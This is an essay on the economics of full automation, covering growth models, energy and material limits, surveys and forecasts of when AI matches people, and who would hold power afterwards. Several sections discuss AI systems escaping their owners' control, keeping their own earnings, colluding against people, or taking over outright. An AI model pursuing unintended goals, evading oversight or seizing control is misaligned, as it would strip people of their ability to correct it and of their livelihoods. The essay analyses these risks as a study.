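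Now suppose machines do so much of the work that capital earns 90% of income. The same 10% growth in capital adds 9% to output, and better technology adds 3.2%, so output grows by 12.2%. Capital then grows by 12.2%, output grows by 14.9%, and growth keeps accelerating. With these numbers, growth accelerates when capital's share of income is above about 68% and fades when it is below. An economy could therefore grow at a fairly ordinary rate through most of its automation and then start to accelerate.

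### Energy, land and materials

Trammell and Korinek point out that physics rules out both infinite output and growth at any constant rate forever. A growth explosion in a model can therefore only describe the period before some resource runs out.

Energy might soon limit rapid growth. People use about 20 terawatts now, and roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use grew by 30% a year along with output, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 35 years. At 2.5% a year, it would take about 370 years. Even if the energy needed for each unit of output halved every five years, output growth of 30% a year would bring energy use to the same point in about 73 years.

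Materials could become scarce sooner. Known copper reserves would last more than forty years at today's rate of mining, but only about ten if mining grew by 30% a year. Higher prices would lead miners to find more ore and manufacturers to use aluminium instead, so copper alone wouldn't stop growth. But in an economy that doubles every few years, people have to solve problems like this for every material, and faster each time.

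Growth could last longer if it came from better designs rather than more things, or if machines could use resources beyond the Earth. Even so, compute growing 20% a year would reach the long-run ceiling Restrepo cites, 10⁵⁴ operations per second, in about 400 years.

Much nearer limits already affect AI. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American developers will complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. Running continuously, these would use about as much electricity as all American homes do now. He expects the construction to cost an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the railways or the highways took. He writes that access to power and suitable sites now matters as much to the expansion of AI as better models and chips. A government that wanted slower growth could limit access to power or sites.

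### What AI has added to American output so far

AI has so far had a small effect on output, mostly through spending on data centres rather than through the work AI does. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the data centre boom had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Data centre spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that paid for imported equipment, which counts towards the output of the countries that made it. The boom in share prices also led people to spend more, bringing the combined effect to about 0.6% of GDP.

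These figures come from a model the Federal Reserve uses, which Furman warns in *What If?* can understate effects. The figures also leave out any gain in productivity. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Other evidence is no stronger. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread, though they still expect AI to have large and lasting effects. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but that productivity grew by only 0.07% on a measure that also accounts for added equipment and for how hard firms work their existing staff and machines.

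Growth has not risen sharply, but hardly any of the models in this section predict that it would have by now. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and people still do nearly all physical work.

### The Chicago Fed survey

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed people between October 2025 and February 2026 about what AI would do to the American economy. Their study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers paid the participants, who spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

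In every group, the median forecast for annual growth from 2025 to 2029 was about 2.5%, compared with around 2% in most official and private forecasts. Participants also forecast growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. The table shows median forecasts of annual growth from 2045 to 2049, with the two groups of AI specialists combined.

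| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% |

The economists' 3.5% is below the 4.06% that US growth averaged from 1951 to 1973, although the population was also growing faster then. The economists most often explained their caution by citing the decades it took for electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

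There is a lot of uncertainty around these medians. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave a 10% chance that growth would exceed 7%, and the typical AI specialist gave a 10% chance that it would exceed 9.3%. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so faster progress in AI would not settle their disagreement about its economic effects.

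Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted finished the survey, so the sample is small and may not be typical. The survey also closed before most of the mathematical results of 2026, so the 14% may be out of date. The forecasts for the rapid scenario should be less out of date because they assume rapid progress. But in that scenario machines surpass people at most tasks, not all, and if weak links matter, the difference between most and all could be very large. The survey is therefore only weak evidence about an economy that no longer needs people, though it is good evidence that few economists expect explosive growth by 2050.

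### Direction, rate and duration

**Direction.** Growth will probably speed up if machines can do all the work it depends on, including research and making more machines. This is true regardless of who builds the machines, when, or with what technique, though a permanent legal cap on compute or energy could keep growth slow. Growth also depends on what the machines produce, since GDP counts what buyers will pay for, and machines with goals of their own might build a great deal that no person wants. If AI takes over only intellectual work and can't invent machines to do the rest, growth might barely change.

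No particular growth rate can be predicted robustly, because the rate depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, how well one task can substitute for another, and how much of their income people reinvest. Reasonable values for these give anything from 2.5% a year to explosive growth. Christiano's tenfold increase would mean growth of 20% or 30% a year, which is possible under Restrepo's assumptions but far above what even the AI specialists in the survey expect by 2050.

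**Duration.** Very fast growth has to end, whatever causes it, so it can only be part of the transition. Growth of 30% a year could last for decades on Earth, and perhaps for a few centuries if machines can use resources beyond Earth. The economy afterwards might be thousands of times larger than today's and growing more slowly, with labour's share of income still close to zero.

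## Who would hold power and whose values would count

If hardly any income goes to workers, nearly all of it goes to whoever owns the machines, unless the machines come to keep it themselves. To keep that income, the owners would have to control machines that think faster and better than they do. Christiano doubted they could, partly because there would be so many machines to manage.

### A thousand workers for every person

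Christiano imagined some of the world's seven billion people trying to manage machines equivalent to seven trillion knowledge workers, or a thousand for every person alive, and then seventy trillion. Someone who spent an eight-hour day checking on a thousand of these workers would have about 29 seconds for each, and with ten thousand she would have about three seconds. The machines would also plan better than she does, so those she left alone would outperform those she supervised closely.

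The number of AIs alone is a weak reason to expect people to lose control. The head of a company with a million employees doesn't check on each of them. She gives goals to a few managers, who pass them down, and auditors tell her when something has gone wrong. People could likewise give goals to a few AI managers. But a chief executive can usually tell when a manager is ignoring her, while the owners of AI managers might have to rely on another AI to tell them. So the argument that people will lose control depends mostly on whether AI managers reliably pursue the goals people give them.

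Christiano also thought people might not try very hard to stay in charge. He expected that most would not care much whether the future's resources belong to agents who share their long-term values. Machines might also argue persuasively that they deserve the same moral standing as people, and a society that agreed would hesitate to take away their property or rights. But he thought a law could keep people in charge, and that it would burden society much less than a law to prevent falling wages or faster growth.

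### Whether ownership would become permanent

In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano (2014) asked why the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had so little predictable effect on today's world. In a very simple model, the effect should have been large. Whoever controls this year's resources controls what they produce next year, so someone who owns 1% of everything and reinvests all of it never falls below 1%. Real fortunes fade for at least four reasons, and he argued that machines could remove each of them.

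| Why fortunes fade now | What machines could change |
| --- | --- |
| Heirs have values of their own | Owners choose the values of their machines, which pass them on unchanged |
| Most income goes to workers, so the owner of 1% of capital gets about 0.3% of world income | Whoever owns 1% of the machines also gets 1% of the income from work |
| Governments tax and redistribute | If machines win political rights, an owner's machines can defend her share |
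| Owners die, and their managers want slightly different things | One machine manager, or copies of it, can carry on indefinitely |

Christiano called this plausible but far from certain. The first row holds only if developers learn to choose an AI's values precisely, which they can't yet do. If they never learn, influence could pass to machines whose values no owner chose, a possibility Christiano also raised.

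Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a simpler version of the argument. Once AI does all work, nobody can get rich by working or by founding a company. Everyone has equally good AI investment advice and earns the same return, so each person's share of wealth stays about the same as when the transition ended.

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel expect the rich to become even richer relative to everyone else instead. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, they note that the rich save more and can invest in private companies closed to small investors. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are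 in debt. Many others own little besides a house, which can't be used to build or run robots. Without a steep worldwide tax on capital, they expect nearly everything to belong eventually to the people who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs.

Such a tax would be easier to justify than today's, since governments would no longer need to reward hard work. But it would be harder to collect, because investors could shift their capital abroad faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she sends all her new investment to the other. If capital earns 5% a year, she needs nearly a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other, but if it earns 100%, she needs less than a year.

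Beren Millidge disagrees that today's owners of capital would keep their position. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), he compares people who hope to live off AI with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players. The fastest growth came from factories and railways, and most of the gains went to the newcomers who built them. Landowners found it hard to invest in all the new industries, just as most people today find it hard to invest in every start-up.

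Millidge thinks AIs could be the next newcomers. Even if human owners lose 1% of their share to AIs in each round of growth, they will have half of it left after 69 rounds. If the economy grows a hundredfold in that time, they will be fifty times richer but control half as much of the world. He expects them to lose practical control sooner, because managers understand a company far better than its shareholders do.

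Christiano had considered a similar objection and argued that if owners keep losing money to whoever is in the right place, then being in the right place is valuable and owners can buy that too. An investor can own the AI that founds the next company, whereas an aristocrat couldn't own the man who built a cotton mill. The history of the aristocracy is therefore better evidence that today's rich could lose out to other people than that people could lose out to machines. For people to lose out to machines, AIs would have to be able to keep what they earn. Millidge largely accepts this, since his remedy is to prevent AIs from trading and supporting themselves independently. He sees little commercial reason to build AIs that can do this on purpose, but he worries that companies will give their AIs a little more autonomy each year.

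### When states and firms stop needing people

People could lose influence even if no AI ever owned anything or disobeyed anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and markets serve people fairly well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because neither governments nor markets could work without them. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

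A government needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its army. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them loyal. If taxes come from AI companies and machines do the policing, a government can neglect or mistreat its citizens and lose much less by doing so.

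*The Intelligence Curse*, by Rudolf Laine and Drago, the critic of the Mechanize essay, describes the same mechanism. It argues that powerful organisations look after people who bring them money or could threaten their power. This affects even work that people want other people to do. Parents may always prefer a human teacher, but a government that no longer profits from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools, and parents without wages can't afford them either.

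*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why competition can keep firms replacing workers with AI even when this ruins their own customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten firms sell to the same public. Replacing a team with AI saves one firm $100,000, but the dismissed workers then spend $150,000 less, spread evenly across all ten firms. The firm bears only $15,000 of that loss, so it gains $85,000. If all ten firms do the same, each saves $100,000 and loses $150,000. An agreement to hold back would need outside enforcement, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

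Voters could still tax the firms and share out the money. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI-run companies, makes this point in response to fears of disempowerment, arguing that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution would make people depend even more on the state. A government that now needs its citizens' taxes would instead decide how much each of them has to live on. Companies that profit from replacing people would also have more money for lobbying. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft and explain the laws.

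Retired people are a reason to doubt that this must happen, because they can keep political power for decades after employers stop needing them. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies pay them generous pensions, largely because they vote. The comparison isn't perfect. Workers have their own reasons to support pensions, since they have parents and expect to grow old, and pensioners have never lived under a government that could manage without workers too.

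Voters may also act while they still have power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Millions of people who had just lost their incomes might well interrupt that progress, as long as the army and the police were still made up of people who might sympathise with them.

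### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and many think such countries suffer from a "resource curse" of poverty and bad government. Both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* rely on a comparison with these states.

Autocracies rich in natural resources have a mixed record. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each was ruled by an autocrat who had been in power since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's small circle kept the money. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes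 taxing AI use, is therefore wrong to list Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) attributes the difference to the threats that rulers faced. Oman's ruling elite was fighting subversion in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over. The paper also tests this explanation statistically across oil-rich and oil-poor countries.

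Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, and its oil fund holds over $300,000 for each citizen. It had a different reason to share this money. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a critical press, long before anyone found oil there. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

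Researchers disagree about whether oil damages democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo argued that comparing countries with one another is misleading, since oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil. They instead followed each country over time, using data back to 1800, and found no such damage. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross reanalysed the same data in *The big oil change* (2014). They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but find a pronounced harmful effect since about 1980. They think oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when the governments of developing countries gained control of oil income that had previously escaped them. Ross's review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases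 some kinds of corruption.

Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that unearned income helps autocrats stay in power, and much weaker evidence that it ends established democracies. They also suggest that countries should build good institutions before the income arrives. But the comparison with AI is loose, since even oil states need people as soldiers and officials.

Being needed usually helps people get good treatment, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. In Qatar, for example, foreigners make up almost nine tenths of the population and do most of the work, yet the state gives its generous benefits to citizens, whose labour it could mostly do without.

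Drago and Laine don't expect Oman's route to work with AI, because a government with good enough surveillance and autonomous drones could stop a revolt before it began. Trammell and Patel answer that ordinary people may still be able to do damage when they aren't needed for production. Advanced AI might increase that power, for example by helping people to engineer viruses. A society that shared power by letting everyone threaten a plague would probably not last long. Trammell and Patel hope that societies can find a safer way to keep real power widely shared, much as going to the gym replaced the exercise that people once got from physical work, but nobody has designed one.

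### Three ways it could turn out

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes three economies: one where people own the machines, one where machines build a separate economy alongside the human one, and one where machines take everything.

**People own the machines.** This outcome requires AI to do what its owners ask and governments to keep protecting human property. For most people to live well, they would also need a share of the returns. Growiec and colleagues favour either giving everyone a stake in the machines or paying everyone an income from taxes on capital. The stakes would have to be non-transferable, or some people would sell theirs and ownership would become concentrated again.

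The payments would have to grow with the economy. A fixed payment of $20,000 a year is a quarter of an average income of $80,000. If incomes grow by 30% a year, the average is about $15 million after twenty years, and the same payment is about 0.1% of it. The payment would still buy whatever had become cheap, but not land or influence. Growiec and colleagues also expect a tax on AI software to raise less and less, because once software is abundant, most income goes to the owners of the computers and robots it runs on.

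**Machines build their own economy.** A company might let its AI decide how to spend what it earns because that helps the company compete, or an AI might take this power for itself. If AIs then save and reinvest, their economy can outgrow the human one without taking anything from people. If AIs start with 1% of all capital and their share grows by 30% a year in absolute terms, while people's capital grows by 3%, AIs will own half of all capital after about twenty years and 99% after about forty. By then, people will have roughly three times as much capital as they started with.

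People's share would shrink like this only if they were unable or unwilling to invest in the machine economy, because anyone who owned part of it would grow richer with it. It would also require AIs to respect human property even when they could ignore it. They might do so because they need property law to deal with one another, and if they took people's property, each AI could worry that its own would be taken next.

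Even law-abiding machines could harm people by outbidding them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues call it absolute disempowerment when people can't afford necessities in an economy that looks rich. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but have a shrinking say in what happens.

One reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* replied that relative disempowerment needn't be a tragedy, because AIs could deserve to inherit the future just as human children do. Whether they deserve it depends on what they would do with it. Christiano would be sad if they used it to pursue a dull goal that people gave them only because it was easy to specify. Children, by contrast, share human nature and grow up among people, so their parents can expect to recognise much of what they care about. An AI that valued friendship or discovery would have a much better claim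 to the future than one that wanted only to maximise a company's profits.

**Machines take everything.** Yudkowsky and Soares expect this because they think developers will fail to give AI the goals they intend, and that almost any other goals would leave no room for people. Their prediction also requires an AI that could defeat everyone who resisted, including any AIs on people's side. Growiec and colleagues think a conflict over energy, land or minerals could lead to this outcome, and that AI would then set people's income, "potentially at zero". They admit this would make their tax proposals irrelevant.

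An AI that was good enough at hacking and strategy might take control while most people still had jobs. People would be safer from any single AI if there were many with different goals that monitored one another, though these AIs could also cooperate against people.

The first outcome could also turn into one of the others. Owners who give their machines more autonomy each year may end up living alongside a machine economy, which may later run short of land. So the first outcome would last only if people never lost control of advanced AI.

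### Whether full automation is desirable

Barnett and colleagues think people should be glad that full automation is coming. They expect cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, faster invention than ever before, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They conclude that the benefits will probably far outweigh the costs and that people should hurry, but they barely try to identify the costs.

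*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to their essay, objects that they argue at length that automation is inevitable but give only "a paragraph and a half of possibilities" to show that the result will be good. Its author also believes that technology largely shapes society, and is worried for that reason. If governments don't depend on their citizens' labour, citizens will live well only if they have some other source of power or their rulers are kind.

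The reply also argues that how a change happens matters even if the outcome is fixed. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours.

The best argument for hurrying, conceded in the same reply, is that delay kills people. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose full automation would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, which is the most favourable assumption for speed. Waiting a year would then result in 60 million deaths. But if the extra year reduced the chance of an AI takeover that killed everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, waiting would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, even counting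 only people alive today. If the year made no difference to that risk, waiting would be a terrible mistake. Whether to hurry therefore depends largely on how much safer people could make AI in the extra time, which Barnett and colleagues don't discuss.

The promised cures also depend on who controls the machines. A government or company that controlled them might treat everyone, since treatment could be very cheap, but would have no economic need to keep anyone healthy. The promised benefits are most likely in only one of the three outcomes, where people own the machines and share the returns.

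### What a strike could still achieve

A strike works when the employer would lose more by going without its workers than by giving in. If software made tax advisers unnecessary and they all then stopped work, tax returns would still be filed and the strike would achieve nothing. This would be true no matter who built the software or when it arrived.

A law that reserved some work for people would preserve those workers' bargaining power, but only until lawmakers changed it. Human judges, for example, could close the courts by striking only while the law required human judges. More workers would keep this power if robots lagged behind. Nurses and electricians could still bring a country to a halt, perhaps more easily than now, and soldiers could still refuse orders. People as a whole would lose the bargaining power that comes from labour only when machines could do all essential work, including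 physical work and policing, though programmers, lawyers and civil servants would lose theirs earlier.

It is much harder to predict who would gain the power that workers lose, because that depends on how AI is developed and governed. It could go to the shareholders of a few companies if the law leaves ownership as it is, to voters if they tax capital while their votes still count, to a ruling party if a state builds the AI, or to the AI itself if developers fail to control its goals. Workers would lose their leverage in all of these cases.

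## When AI could match people at all intellectual work: the forecasts

Workers will lose that leverage whenever machines can do all essential work, but the date matters to anyone choosing a career or writing a law. Forecasts of that date are almost as old as AI research, and the early ones were badly wrong. Herbert Simon, who helped found the field, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. By 1985 computers could run a payroll and play decent chess, but they couldn't hold a conversation.

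Simon's mistake about the date is weak evidence about whether machines will ever do all this work. He had made a similar mistake in 1958, when he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 29 years after that deadline, and AI began to settle famous open problems 58 years after it. By 1980 the forecast had clearly failed, but anyone who concluded from this that computers would never win would have been wrong.

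If nothing could count against the claim, though, Drago is right to call it unfalsifiable. Time passing without such AI counts against it a little, provided forecasters say when they expect the AI to arrive. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that AI will ever do all intellectual work, and thinks that if this happens, it is equally likely to happen in any of the next hundred years. Her confidence should fall to 67% after fifty years without such AI, and to 29% after ninety.

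Better evidence would be a field where experts can tell good work from bad and companies have spent heavily on AI for decades, but AI's results have levelled off well below those of the best people. Nobody has found such a field yet, though companies have spent at today's scale for only a few years.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. All had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to ignore work where being human is an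 advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers would adopt.

Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average reached 50%, along with the results of two earlier surveys.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of FAOL by | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
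| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) makes very little sense. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do the job, or very nearly do it. Anyone who expects HLMI in 2047 should expect FAOL at about the same time.

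Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Before giving a date, the FAOL group forecast the automation of four particular jobs and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date. The other difference is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

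Another change of wording had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half gave its chance of arriving within set numbers of years. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area had progressed towards human level since they began working in it. Projecting that progress forward gave a typical answer of 19 years. So depending on the question, researchers expected human-level AI in anywhere from 17 to 93 years.

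The answers are therefore poor evidence about the date. Changes between surveys should be more informative, because the wording stayed nearly the same. The date for HLMI moved by only one year over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT's release. But even the changes are erratic, since the date for FAOL moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier.

Survey respondents expected only six of 39 specific tasks to take AI more than ten years. One of the six was solving a Millennium Prize problem, and AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey.

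AI researchers weren't the only people who expected slower progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen. Simon's forecasts would have failed such a test in the 1960s, so this result is a reason to take the companies' short-range forecasts seriously. But 18 months is too short a period to give much reason to trust anyone's forecast for 2040.

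### Forecasts from spring 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters for new forecasts every month. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey in April and May, AGI means an AI system on sale that does two things:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
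- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that this doesn't happen before 2100. Multiplying the forecast probabilities by the 80% chance that it does gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the calculation uses medians. People could also keep working after AI meets the definition. A tax adviser who charges $300 could compete with a system that costs $1,500, and she would still be needed if talking with the client fell in the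 tenth of tasks that AI does badly.

Part of the panel's forecast already looks too slow. Experts gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. Before the survey closed, METR found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had that success rate on tasks of just over three hours. If that task length has since doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's standard measure has, it passed eight hours around October 2026.

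FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks how well-known forecasters have changed their predictions. Despite its title, it defines the milestone as AI being able to do "most" purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, and FutureSearch admits that some of the forecasts fit this definition only loosely. From 2023 to early 2025, most forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025, nearly everyone who changed their date moved it later, including Amodei and the users of Metaculus. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier.

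Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change their minds. If someone expects next month's news to bring her date forward, she should bring it forward now. FutureSearch's forecaster admits he has a good idea which way his next update will go, which suggests his April date was too late by his own standards.

Definitions also matter more as the dates get closer. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. It counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%, at which point people would hardly be needed. A much earlier milestone is when AI could first make any progress at all without those staff, though they would still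 be very valuable then.

### From faster coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, has a detailed model of how AI might get from one milestone to the next. It uses these three on the way to superintelligence:

- **Automated Coder.** The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
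- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** The company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In August the AI Futures Project began to forecast the first milestone mainly from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so the simple version of the model subtracts one from the uplift and assumes that the result doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. Counting from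 August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The table shows what happens to that date when one input changes.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

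The forecast depends heavily on the starting uplift, which nobody can measure well, and little on the final threshold. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of the results from a METR experiment. METR thinks the experiment understated the effect because engineers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

The later dates depend on a feedback loop. The model tracks effective compute, the compute used for training adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the coding and gets better at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Faster coding and better choices improve the software, which increases effective compute again. In August the group added a delay because a company has to train a model before it benefits from a new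 idea, and this made the fastest takeoffs less likely. The three main forecasters agree that the best researchers' taste is about four times as valuable as the median researcher's, but Kokotajlo expects faster improvement in AI's taste than Eli Lifland does.

The group also forecast the first milestone from METR's time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and got similar dates. This gives Kokotajlo some confidence. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method, and the group says it may have leaned towards numbers that confirmed its views. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, down from the model's 70%, because he thought the model's forecast was overconfident.

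According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had seen AI agents improve at coding faster than they expected.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A much bigger change came in November, after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and test of success, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

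Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the models' score on a combination of many benchmarks has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with research explained perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check that guess properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

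Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret the result to mean that AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. This surprised them, because three months earlier even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Others were surprised too, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

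Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters in the group now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a law like the one Amodei proposes could make them wrong even if the model is sound.

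Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

The cause of the acceleration matters because only some causes would lead to further acceleration. If AI is speeding up AI research, each better model should speed up development of the next. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. If the cause was a one-off improvement in training, Anthropic would continue at its new, faster pace without accelerating further.

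One rival explanation is compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute that researchers use to test ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

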